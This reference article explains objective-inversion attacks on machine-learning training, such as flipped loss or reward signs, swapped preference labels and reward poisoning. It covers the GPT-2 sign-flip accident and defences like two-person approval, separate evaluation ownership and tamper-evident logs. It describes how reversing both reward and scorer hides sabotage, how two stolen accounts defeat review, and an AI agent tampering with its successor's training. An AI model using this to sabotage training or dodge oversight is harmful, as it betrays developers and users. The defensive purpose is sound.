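# Defending machine-learning pipelines against attacks that reverse the training objective

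## What an objective-inversion attack is

An objective-inversion attack is a deliberate change to the process that trains a machine-learning model, so that training favours what the developers meant it to penalise. Developers choose a number that measures performance, called the training objective, rather than writing out the behaviour they want as a list of rules. They then run a program that adjusts the model to make that number as low or as high as possible. The program works equally well in the opposite direction, and a misplaced minus sign or two swapped columns of data can be enough to reverse it. Defences come partly from ordinary computer security, such as limits on who may edit code, and partly from research on how neural networks learn.

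### How a training pipeline works

A training pipeline is the data, code and settings that produce a finished model. In the simplest case, supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the word "cat". The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, to turn the input into an output θ(x). A formula called the loss compares that output with the label and gives a high value when they match poorly.

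Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, set out the rest of the cycle. From the loss value ℓ = L(θ(x), y) the code computes the gradient, g = ∇ℓ, which gives for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. A separate component, the optimiser, then moves every parameter a small distance against the gradient. In its plainest form the step is

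θ_new = θ_old − γg

where γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Over many thousands of repetitions the loss comes down.

Large language models go through several rounds of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect and filter data, pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and then refine it in post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the objective is a reward that training raises instead of a loss that it lowers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Its score then serves as the reward. A KL penalty in the objective usually keeps the model's output close to that of the original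 model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

During training, the pipeline saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and scores them on examples held back from training. It then uses a rule to pick the best checkpoint. Developers evaluate that checkpoint further, often do another round of post-training, and release the model once the results meet their specification.

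### Full and conditional inversion

Normal training lowers the loss ℓ, averaged over all the examples. Under full inversion, the pipeline lowers −ℓ instead, which raises ℓ for every input. OpenAI researchers once produced a full inversion by accident while refining GPT-2, an early language model. Under conditional inversion, the pipeline raises ℓ only for inputs that meet some condition, such as a topic, a name or a phrase, and the model behaves normally on the rest. A fully inverted filter for abusive messages would pass the abuse and block everything else, while a conditionally inverted one might do so only when a message mentions a particular company.

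Conditional inversion is a special case of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when an input contains some trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks, labelling ordinary inputs correctly and giving inputs with the trigger a label the attacker chose. One of their examples is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative but marks every review containing a certain name as positive. This inverts the model's judgement only on negative reviews containing the name, because the positive ones would have been marked positive anyway.

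They also point out that a trigger that occurs naturally in ordinary inputs has to be rare, because the two tasks require different answers on inputs containing it and no model can be accurate on both. A conditional inversion that covered a large share of normal traffic would therefore show up in the ordinary accuracy figures.

### Where the pipeline encodes direction

Whether a number should go up or down is a convention, and a typical pipeline fixes it in at least six places.

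The earliest place to reverse the objective is the order of the answers in the preference data. In the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for a widely used post-training library, each record has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. In its example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Swapping the two answers teaches the model the opposite preference, but the text of the record still looks sensible.

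The usual loss for a reward model r on one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair gives exactly the same loss as keeping the data unchanged and replacing r with −r. In the ideal case, training on a fully swapped dataset therefore produces the intended reward model with its sign reversed.

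The reward's sign also appears in code. Most optimisers minimise the quantity they are given, so a programmer who wants to maximise a reward passes in its negative. *Want to maximise a function*, a thread on the forum of the PyTorch software library, gives the standard advice: "To maximize, you just flip the sign." A correct pipeline therefore probably already contains a minus sign, and deleting it does as much damage as adding one where none belongs.

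Much the same is true of the sign of the loss. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* explains how to replace the library's default loss with a custom function, which is a routine change. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories checked the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the array that holds it) but not its value. A negated loss has the same shape as a correct one, so it would pass these tests. The researchers regarded manual code review as the only defence that open-source frameworks had at the time.

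The optimiser step comes next. PyTorch's basic optimiser, *SGD*, has a setting named "maximize", off by default, which negates the gradient before the update. The optimiser adds weight decay after this negation, so the decay still pulls all parameters towards zero even though the objective has changed sign.

The rule that picks the best checkpoint also depends on whether higher or lower scores are better. Hugging Face's example tracks perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and sets "greater_is_better" to false because lower is better. With the opposite value, the pipeline would keep the worst checkpoint. Perplexity normally falls during training, so that checkpoint would tend to be an early one, and the developers would end up with an undertrained model rather than one that had learned the reverse of its task. In a post on the company's forum, *Making sense of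 duplicate arguments in Huggingface's hyperparameter search work flow*, a user complains that one common workflow has three such settings with different names, and asks how they relate.

The last component is the evaluation scorer, the code that turns a model's outputs into scores. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* leaves this function to the user's own script, since the right metric depends on the task. Reversing the scorer gives a bad model good scores without changing the gradient. If the checkpoint rule uses those scores, the reversal also changes which model is kept.

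Reversals on the path from label to parameter update combine like minus signs, so two of them cancel out. If a reward has the wrong sign and the optimiser is set to maximise by mistake, the model still trains more or less as intended. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a single line whether the direction is right, and has to follow the whole path or test the end result.

### The same act under other names

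Researchers have mostly studied these reversals under other names and as one case of a broader problem. Label flipping is the oldest example. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as switching training labels while leaving the data unchanged, and traces it to 2011 work by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to language models, where a flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers. It also notes that annotators make mistakes, so a dataset will contain some reversed pairs even without an attack.

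*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes flipping from data injection, in which the attacker adds new records. Flipping is more constrained because the attacker can use only the existing comparisons, and the effect of any one flip on the finished model is hard to predict. For a simplified form of DPO, however, the paper shows that each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. Defenders can also use this property to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

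"Reward poisoning" is the usual term when the target is the reward in RLHF. *RLHFPoison* describes a hostile annotator who reverses selected rankings so that the model writes longer, costlier answers, and reports that the model's safety training survived. Selective flips can evidently serve aims other than reversing the whole objective. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use "code poisoning" for an attack on the code instead of the data. Their own attack adds a hidden term to the loss and keeps the original one. "Tampering" covers all of these attacks, as well as direct changes to a trained model's parameters.

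Attacks on code have received much less attention than attacks on data. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023), a British reference guide, mentions attacks on a model's codebase in a footnote, as "theoretically possible, but not discussed here". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats poisoned data as the main route and leaves bugs planted in training infrastructure out of scope. Anyone defending the sign of a loss function against tampering must therefore draw a good deal of evidence from experiments on labels and triggers.

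Model inversion has a similar name but is a different kind of attack, one on privacy. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023), the attacker trains a second network to reconstruct input data from a model's outputs, and measures success by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The attack does not change the target model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies data reconstruction as a privacy compromise in its taxonomy of attacks. Objective inversion fits better under integrity violation, which covers interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the adversary's.

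Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable or less efficient, and "model subversion" for attacks that make it advance the attacker's interests. They consider sabotage fairly easy to spot because performance monitoring and standard benchmarks show the loss of ability. The interference for which ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 counts as sabotage. An objective inversion can be either, depending on how much ability the model keeps after the sign of its objective is flipped.

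Finally, reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well that its designers did not foresee, without an intruder or any change to the objective. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. Comparing the running code with the approved code would not detect reward hacking, so the remedies differ.

### Who could carry one out

An outsider with stolen credentials can reach whatever the account's owner could reach. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which foreign operatives phish several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters from the inside and then poison public code that the next model will learn from. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. An outsider without credentials can do far less. They can plant text on the open internet, which may not survive filtering, or press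 "thumbs up" on bad answers in a product whose developer trains on user feedback. Neither method gives them access to the code that sets the sign of the training objective.

An insider has legitimate access and knows where monitoring is weak. Engineers who work on training may be able to tamper with all six places, including the scorer. Senior executives often work directly with less of the pipeline but, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, can override security controls and influence internal reviews.

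Someone who writes a software library that the pipeline imports needs no account at the target. NIST counts third-party libraries, often open source, among the code an attacker might modify, and *(A)iSpy* (2026) examines how a compromised training library could cause general damage or insert backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this attacker blind because he sees neither the actual data nor the resulting model. He knows the task and the general kind of data, but cannot correct his code once it has shipped. Their attack therefore had to balance its hidden loss term carefully against the real loss. A full inversion needs no such balancing, so the attacker's blindness does little to protect against it.

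A supplier that runs the training service can also see the customer's preference data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies a platform that searches this data for records on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers only in those records. The reward model then learns the wrong preferences on that topic, which amounts to a conditional inversion by a toolmaker.

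An AI agent with write access can change any file or setting its permissions cover. Banerjee and Aarne describe a misaligned agent that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They present this as a near-future danger and note that developers already use models to write code and hope to automate AI research with them, which would give such an agent the opportunity to tamper. An agent that isn't hostile can also reverse a sign through an ordinary coding mistake.

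### What a defence can answer

A defence against any of these people or programs can control who may change the objective, detect whether it has changed, and determine what happens if it has.

Access control and approval rules limit what the intruder, the lone insider and the agent are permitted to do, but they do little about a library that the developers chose to install. Signed code, records of each file's origin, monitoring of the training run and evaluation of the result can all reveal a change, provided the attacker does not also control the check. If an attacker reverses both the reward and the scorer, the evaluation will show good results, so developers have reason to keep a reference set, a small collection of examples whose labels they store and verify outside the pipeline. Developers can also limit the consequences by choosing an objective that does less harm with its sign reversed,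 or by preparing the network so that it learns a harmful objective slowly or badly. These measures matter most when both permissions and checks have failed.

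## How a model behaves when its objective is reversed

Reversing a training objective can ruin a model, or it can leave the model just as capable but optimized for the wrong goal. Developers will quickly notice a ruined model because it produces nonsense. A model that remains capable still writes fluent text or gives definite answers, and only the content is wrong. The outcome depends mostly on the objective's formula and which of its terms change sign.

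### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers and language models usually learn from a loss called cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 4.61 at p = 0.01, and 13.8 at p = 0.000001. It can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, because each tenfold drop in p adds 2.3.

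Normal training raises log p, the log-probability of the correct word, toward its upper limit of zero, while reversed training lowers it without limit. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, a model can always raise its loss further, either by lowering its score for the correct word or by raising its scores for other words.

The gradient also does not slow reversed training down. A network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. In normal training, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the updates become small. In reversed training, p approaches 0 and the gradient stays close to −1, so each step pushes the logit down by about the same amount. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*,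 make the same argument for a simple linear classifier and conclude that the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

One way to judge the damage is to compare the model's loss with ln K, where K is the number of classes. A model that gives every class a probability of 1/K has a loss of ln K on every example, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 10.8 for the 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) in GPT-2's vocabulary. If a model's average loss is above ln K, its probabilities are worse than uniform guessing. Reversed training raises the loss above ln K and continues to increase it.

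Faults other than a reversed objective can push the loss past ln K, the loss from uniform guessing. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, so ln K is 0.69. It is nearly certain of every answer, but it is wrong on one example in ten, and on those examples it gives the correct class a probability of one in a million. Its average loss is about 1.4, twice the guessing level, even though it is right 90% of the time.

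A reversed classifier's behavior depends on how many wrong answers are available. With two classes there is only one, so pushing down the probability of the correct class raises the other by the same amount. The resulting model still distinguishes the classes well but gives the opposite label, like the inverted abuse filter in the previous section, and swapping its two outputs would repair it. With ten classes the model only has to avoid the right one, and its accuracy can fall well below the 10% expected from random guessing. A language model has tens of thousands of wrong next words available at every step, and nearly all of them would make the sentence incoherent.

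Zhang and colleagues observed this breakdown in experiments on "unlearning", in which developers deliberately reverse the loss to make a model forget certain data. They used a model that had already learned TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. When they reversed the loss on the biographies of 5% of these authors, the model's performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish. For a short time before this collapse, the unlearning worked roughly as intended. A brief reversal may therefore damage a model without causing the collapse that would reveal it.

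The experiment also bears on conditional inversion, because reversing the loss on only a small part of the data damaged the whole model. Adding a normal loss on the remaining data usually helps. But according to Zhang and colleagues, TOFU reports that no method in this family struck a satisfactory balance when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. An attacker who negated cross-entropy for one topic would probably struggle to keep the rest of the model intact.

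Defenders should not rely on this collapse, however, because it happens when log p has no lower bound, not whenever a model is trained to get things wrong. Zhang and colleagues replaced log p with a formula that levels off as p approaches zero. The model then produced more sensible text and achieved reasonable results even when it had to forget half of the biographies.

### Preference loss

The loss for reward models behaves quite differently when someone reverses it by swapping the labels. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B, and write d for the difference r(A) − r(B). On honest data the loss for this pair is

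−log σ(r(A) − r(B)) = −log σ(d)

With the labels swapped, the record lists B as preferred, and the loss becomes −log σ(r(B) − r(A)), or −log σ(−d). Now replace the reward model r with its mirror image, r′ = −r. Its loss on the swapped record is

−log σ(r′(B) − r′(A)) = −log σ(−r(B) + r(A)) = −log σ(d)

This equals the original model's score on the honest record. The equality holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over the dataset, and the lowest loss that training can reach is the same in both cases.

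Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 0. On honest data, σ(2) is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. On the swapped record, the same model has a loss of 2.127, so training will move away from that model. The mirror-image model, with r(A) = −2 and r(B) = 0, has a loss of 0.127 on the swapped record.

A training run on swapped data can match an honest run at every step, as well as at its end point. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes how developers build a reward model by adding a final layer with random weights to a language model. They draw these weights from a distribution centred on zero, so any set of starting weights is exactly as likely as its negative. If the swapped run starts from the negative of the honest run's weights and sees the same examples in the same order, each intermediate model is the mirror image of its honest counterpart and has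 the same loss. An engineer could not tell from the two loss curves which run was honest. Accuracy on held-out comparisons would not help either if the attacker had swapped those too, and only a reference set labelled outside the pipeline would distinguish the two runs.

Partial swapping, by contrast, leaves a trace. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models it with a simple formula. If people prefer A with probability p and each record has a chance ε of being reversed, the data will show A as preferred with probability

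(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

At ε = 1 this becomes 1 − p, so the preference is reversed. The table gives the lowest average loss that any reward model could reach on pairs where 90% of people prefer A.

| Share of records swapped | Records listing A as preferred | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.471 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.471 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.325 |

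The loss is worst when half of the records have reversed labels, because the data then contain no information about which answer is better. Beyond that point the loss improves again, since data with every label reversed are statistically as clean as data with none reversed.

A partial swap can be hard to detect because honest preference data are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the most positive of four passages. Two hired labellers made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time. A dataset with this much honest disagreement already has a high loss, and a moderate number of hostile swaps would raise it only a little.

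Much of this carries over to DPO, which has no separate reward model. Huang and colleagues explain that a DPO-trained model defines a reward implicitly, as β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the trained model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before DPO, and β is a constant. The lowest possible loss is the same on swapped data as on honest data, but the model that reaches it has an implicit reward of the opposite sign. The two training runs may follow different paths, though, because a language model's probabilities must add up to one, a constraint that reward scores don't have.

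### Reward with a KL penalty

A mirror-image reward model is only a set of scores. To see what a language model does with them, one has to look at the reinforcement learning stage. In Ziegler and colleagues' setup, the total reward for an output y is

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here r is the reward model's score, ρ is the probability of y under the original language model, and π is its probability under the model in training. The second term, the KL penalty, grows when the model in training produces text that is unlikely under the original, and β sets the penalty's strength.

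The best possible model for this objective has a known form:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the formula for R. The average reward then becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π*), where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Since KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, the average reward is highest when π is π*.

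The model can therefore only reweight outputs that the original model already produces. For example, suppose outputs A, B and C have original probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is then 7.39 for A, 1 for B and 0.135 for C. Multiplying these factors by the original probabilities gives 3.69, 0.4 and 0.0135, and dividing each result by their sum, 4.11, gives the intended model's probabilities. Reversing only the reward swaps the factors for A and C.

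| Output | Original model | Reward | Intended model | Only the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 89.9% | 5.6% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 9.7% | 33.2% |
| C | 10% | −1 | 0.3% | 61.2% |

The intended model almost never produces C, the worst output, but reversing the reward makes C the most common output. The KL penalty keeps its proper sign, so the reversed model still favours text that was probable under the original model. It therefore remains fluent but has the opposite preferences. A weaker penalty makes the reversed model more extreme, and at β = 0.1 it would produce C more than 99.9% of the time.

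If the KL penalty is reversed along with the reward, training maximises −r(y) + β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), which moves the model as far as possible from π*. The model no longer gains by spreading its probability over several outputs, and does best by putting all of it on the single output that π* is least likely to produce. In the example, this is C, with a value of 2.15.

But a real language model can also produce nonsense. Suppose a fourth output, D, is a string of random words with a reward of 0 and an original probability of one in a million. Its value is 0.5 × 13.8, or 6.9, well above C's. D would have the highest value with any reward between −1 and 1 because its bonus for being improbable is so large.

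This bonus is far larger at realistic scales. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote continuations of 24 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. There are about 10^113 such continuations, so some must have a probability below 10^−112 under the original model. At β = 0.5, each of these would earn a bonus of more than 100. Meaningful sentences cannot earn that much, so the model learns to write gibberish.

The formula for π* describes the best possible model, and actual training only approaches it. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two on a task with a known reward. They found a significant gap after two million training samples, but more training largely closed it. They also removed the penalty without reversing the reward, and the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" instead of happy sentences. A reward model trained on comparisons of ordinary text evidently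 gives high scores to some strange text, and a model needs the penalty to write readable prose.

### The GPT-2 accident

A reversed objective is dangerous when the model stays coherent, as OpenAI found by accident in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue book passages in a positive and happy tone when a code change introduced a bug that "flipped the sign of the reward". They would normally have expected this to produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model wrote natural language with the kind of content the original reward scored lowest.

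This description seems to contradict the derivation above, in which reversing both terms produces gibberish. The likely explanation is that "the reward" here means the total R, which already includes the penalty. Write k for log(π/ρ), so that the intended total is r − βk. Flipping the total alone gives −r + βk, and this would indeed produce incoherent text. If the bug also flips the penalty inside the total, the result is

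−(r + βk) = −r − βk

The penalty has changed sign twice, which restores its original sign, while the reward has changed sign once. This case is in the "only the reward reversed" column of the table.

A video script posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user Writer gives the same reconstruction. It suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign from code used in both places, but adds that OpenAI never published the exact details. Only this combination of the two signs fits the reported outcome.

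The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive passages as strongly negative and never to choose them, even if the tone was cheerful. Reversing the reward therefore gave this content the highest reward. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

The KL penalty did not prevent this because it allows considerable drift. For the sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β to keep the model 10 nats from the original (nats are the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). A model that far away could always write a type of text that the original produced about once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run had the same target, the reversed reward could have made the model write explicit text constantly even if the original rarely did.

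The researchers were asleep during the run, so they found the problem only after training had finished. An automatic check on the reward might not have helped, because an optimiser raises whatever number it receives. If the code recorded the reward after flipping it, the curve would have climbed as it does in a healthy run.

The labellers were in a better position to notice, but had no way to intervene. The labelling system sent them a passage with four continuations and accepted only the number of the best one. If all four were explicit, a labeller could only choose the least bad. Writer also describes labellers voting down explicit text all night and making the model worse by doing so. The paper mentions no such loop, although one is possible in principle because the team retrained the reward model on fresh labels during some runs.

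OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) repeats the account and the proposed safeguard, which would let any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong, much as a Toyota factory worker can halt the assembly line by pulling the Andon cord. This would probably have worked here, since a single sample was enough to show the problem. It would work less well against a subtler reversal, because a labeller who saw four gloomy continuations of a gloomy passage would have little reason to stop the run. The safeguard also depends on people seeing new samples during the run, and some of OpenAI's experiments collected all their labels beforehand.

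The fault lasted for one run and, as far as published accounts go, did no harm outside the company. It still shows that someone can fully reverse a language model's objective and leave the model fluent without skill or intent.

### A deliberate reversal in drug discovery

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) later reversed an objective on purpose, as a warning. The system normally designs medicines and penalizes predicted toxicity, but they made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, Suuberg (2022) quotes the published result of 40,000 candidate compounds.

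As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses, nobody made or tested any of the compounds, so their toxicity remains a prediction. The demonstration is evidence that such a system is easy to redirect. As with GPT-2, the change affected which outputs the system was optimized to produce, but not its general ability. A system is exposed to this kind of reversal whenever its objective contains an accurate measure of something dangerous, which is one reason to look for objectives without a dangerous minimum.

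### Reversing only some of the rewards

An attacker may be able to reach only part of the training signal. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested this on a program that defended a simulated network of 32 machines against an intruder spreading towards a critical server. At each step the program could isolate or reconnect a machine, move the server or do nothing, and its reward depended on how much of the network it had saved.

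The researchers then reversed the sign of the reward on up to 5% of the program's experiences, choosing those that would raise its loss the most. The loss rose, but the program still learned the best actions in the end. The attack only delayed this, although the delay could be significant.

Reversing the sign of a small, random share of rewards should not change which action is best. If an action earns a reward of 1 and 5% of its rewards change sign, its average reward falls to 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. All the other rewards shrink in the same proportion, so the order of the actions changes only when more than half of the rewards have the wrong sign. Han and colleagues' flips were not random, so this rough calculation does not strictly apply, but their result is consistent with it.

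The same team did much more damage by falsifying what the program observed. When they misreported two machines at every step, the average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for one learning algorithm and from 20 to 4.9 for another. The two attacks' results aren't directly comparable, because the false readings affected every experience while the reversed rewards affected only 5%.

The result also offers little reassurance about conditional inversion. An attacker who controls 5% of a dataset can use all of it on one topic, and may then control every example on that topic. In that case the inversion is complete within the topic, because the other 95% of the dataset has no examples to counteract it. Han and colleagues' attack aimed to raise the overall loss rather than to change a particular decision.

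### Reversed rewards for correct answers

Developers now also train language models on mathematics and other subjects in which a program can check the answer. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a reversed reward favours any wrong answer, and nearly all possible answers are wrong. The model would probably break rather than become a skilled deceiver, because a subtle error gets the same reward as an absurd one.

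*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the first half of this expectation. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen before. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable. Inverted rewards made performance collapse rapidly, which a developer monitoring accuracy would have noticed.

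Partly wrong rewards are harder to notice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science problems, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. Llama models got worse once half the answers were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every level of corruption, because the model learned the wrong answers about as readily as the right ones. As with swapped preferences, the training curve measured how well the model fitted the labels, correct or not.

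These results appear to conflict with the simple averaging argument, since Qwen still improved when most of its labels were wrong. It may have improved partly because some models do better on familiar tests after almost any training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a well-known set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have also seen substantial gains with incorrect rewards.

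One explanation for the gains is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing tendencies, or to the model's general ability. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. The gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, so a developer who wants to check whether a reward still favors the intended behavior needs test questions that are newer than the model.

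## Access control and approval of changes

Anyone who wants to reverse a training objective has to change a file or a setting. A company can limit who can change these and require a second person to review each change, as banks have long done for large transfers. A training pipeline is harder to guard than bank transfers because many engineers and programs legitimately change it every day, and a harmful edit may be a single character.

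The parts that most need guarding are the six described earlier, from the preference data to the evaluation scorer.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Most engineers need to read the reward code, but few need to change it. The training job has to read code and data and save checkpoints, so it can run under an account with permission to do only those things. A labelling tool can be allowed to add comparisons but not to change existing ones.

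These limits work well against an outsider with a stolen password. An intruder who has phished a salesperson or a researcher on an unrelated project still can't edit the loss. The limits also restrict AI agents. An agent assigned to speed up data loading needs no access to the reward code, and without that access it can't reverse the reward, either deliberately or by mistake.

Least privilege does not stop an attack by the engineer who maintains the reward code. It also does little against a compromised library, because the library runs with the permissions of the training job that imports it. The library's author can change the reward calculation without editing any of the company's files.

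File permissions also don't stop someone from changing settings when starting a run. Many pipelines let the person who launches a job override its settings, and PyTorch's "maximize" option is one such setting. Somebody could train a model in the wrong direction without changing any protected file. A company therefore has to control who may launch the runs that lead to a released model, and which settings they may pass in.

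Access also has to end when the need for it ends. A news report from Hong Kong, 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), describes a Beijing company that told one of its AI departments three times in the summer of 2024 to move its files off a server cluster it would no longer be allowed to use. Nobody disabled the old logins. In September an engineer from that department signed in with his old password and used top-level administrator rights to delete another department's directory. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after 89 terabytes of data had been lost, including training material and the company's own models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. He deleted data rather than changing a training objective, but with the same rights he could probably have edited a file instead, and staff would have had much less reason to notice.

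### Separate owners for training and evaluation

Different teams should own the reward and the scorer, and neither team should be able to edit the other's code, because reversing both hides the damage. The evaluation team also keeps the reference set and decides when to use it.

When one team controls the reward and another controls the scorer, a lone insider on either team can't hide a full inversion of the training objective. An engineer who reverses the reward can't make the test results look right. One who reverses the scorer changes only the reported scores, as long as those scores aren't used to select checkpoints. The same limits apply to an intruder who has taken over one account, or an agent that works for one team.

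Separate training and evaluation teams can be less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. If both teams import the same function for comparing two answers, one edit to that function reverses both training and evaluation. This is a common-cause failure, in which two defences fail at once because they rely on the same faulty part. A systems administrator with rights over both repositories and a manager in charge of both teams are also shared dependencies. Checking the separation requires tracing what each team imports and who can change it.

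An honest scorer will miss a conditional inversion that affects only one topic if the evaluation team has no test questions about that topic, even if the company has separated the teams well.

### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author approves it. The repository software should enforce this rule, rather than relying on people to follow it, by blocking any change that lacks the second person's approval. It should also cancel the approval if the author edits the change afterwards. Otherwise an insider could get a harmless version approved and then add a minus sign that reverses the training objective.

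Requiring a second person to approve each change stops an insider who acts openly and alone, and an intruder with a single stolen account. Both now have to fool or recruit a reviewer. However, an intruder with two accounts can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. The operatives in the fictional attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report could do this, because they hold several engineers' credentials. An AI agent that can act through two people's accounts could do the same.

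Two people can approve a library update in good faith without seeing that it alters the training loss. The company's own repository may show only that a version number has changed from 4.1 to 4.2, while the altered loss is in the library's code, among thousands of lines that somebody else wrote.

xAI's chatbot Grok is a public example of change approval failing. In May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt on 14 May without authorisation, circumventing the company's review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The promise of new checks implies that the old process had depended at least partly on people choosing to follow it. In February 2025, users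 had found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had made that change without asking anyone.

A system prompt is text that the model reads before each conversation. Editing it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text. A reversed training objective alters the parameters, and the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again. The Grok changes also affected public replies almost at once, while a reversed reward might affect training for days before anyone reads what the model produces.

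### Tamper-evident logs

A log records who changed what and when. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing or deleting an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. A company can also write its logs to storage that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. For a training objective, the log should cover both edits to files and the settings each run actually started with, because people can override settings at launch.

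Logs deter insiders who expect to stay anonymous, though they cannot block a change by themselves. They also shorten the search for the cause after a failure. If a model turns out to prefer the wrong answers, a complete log lets investigators list every change to the reward path since the last good run.

The log does less to deter an attacker with a stolen account, because it will name the account's owner, or a state that doesn't mind being discovered after the model has shipped. For a library written outside the company, the log shows little more than when the company installed it. Someone also has to read the log. The Beijing engineer's deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone intervened.

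### Insider-threat programmes

Technical controls work poorly against people with legitimate access to the system. Insider-threat programmes are meant to reduce how many of these people want to do harm and to detect those who do sooner. They typically include background checks, a review of access when someone changes jobs, alerts for unusual activity, and a way for colleagues to report concerns. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers of the most advanced models strengthen these programmes. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely, and list foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives.

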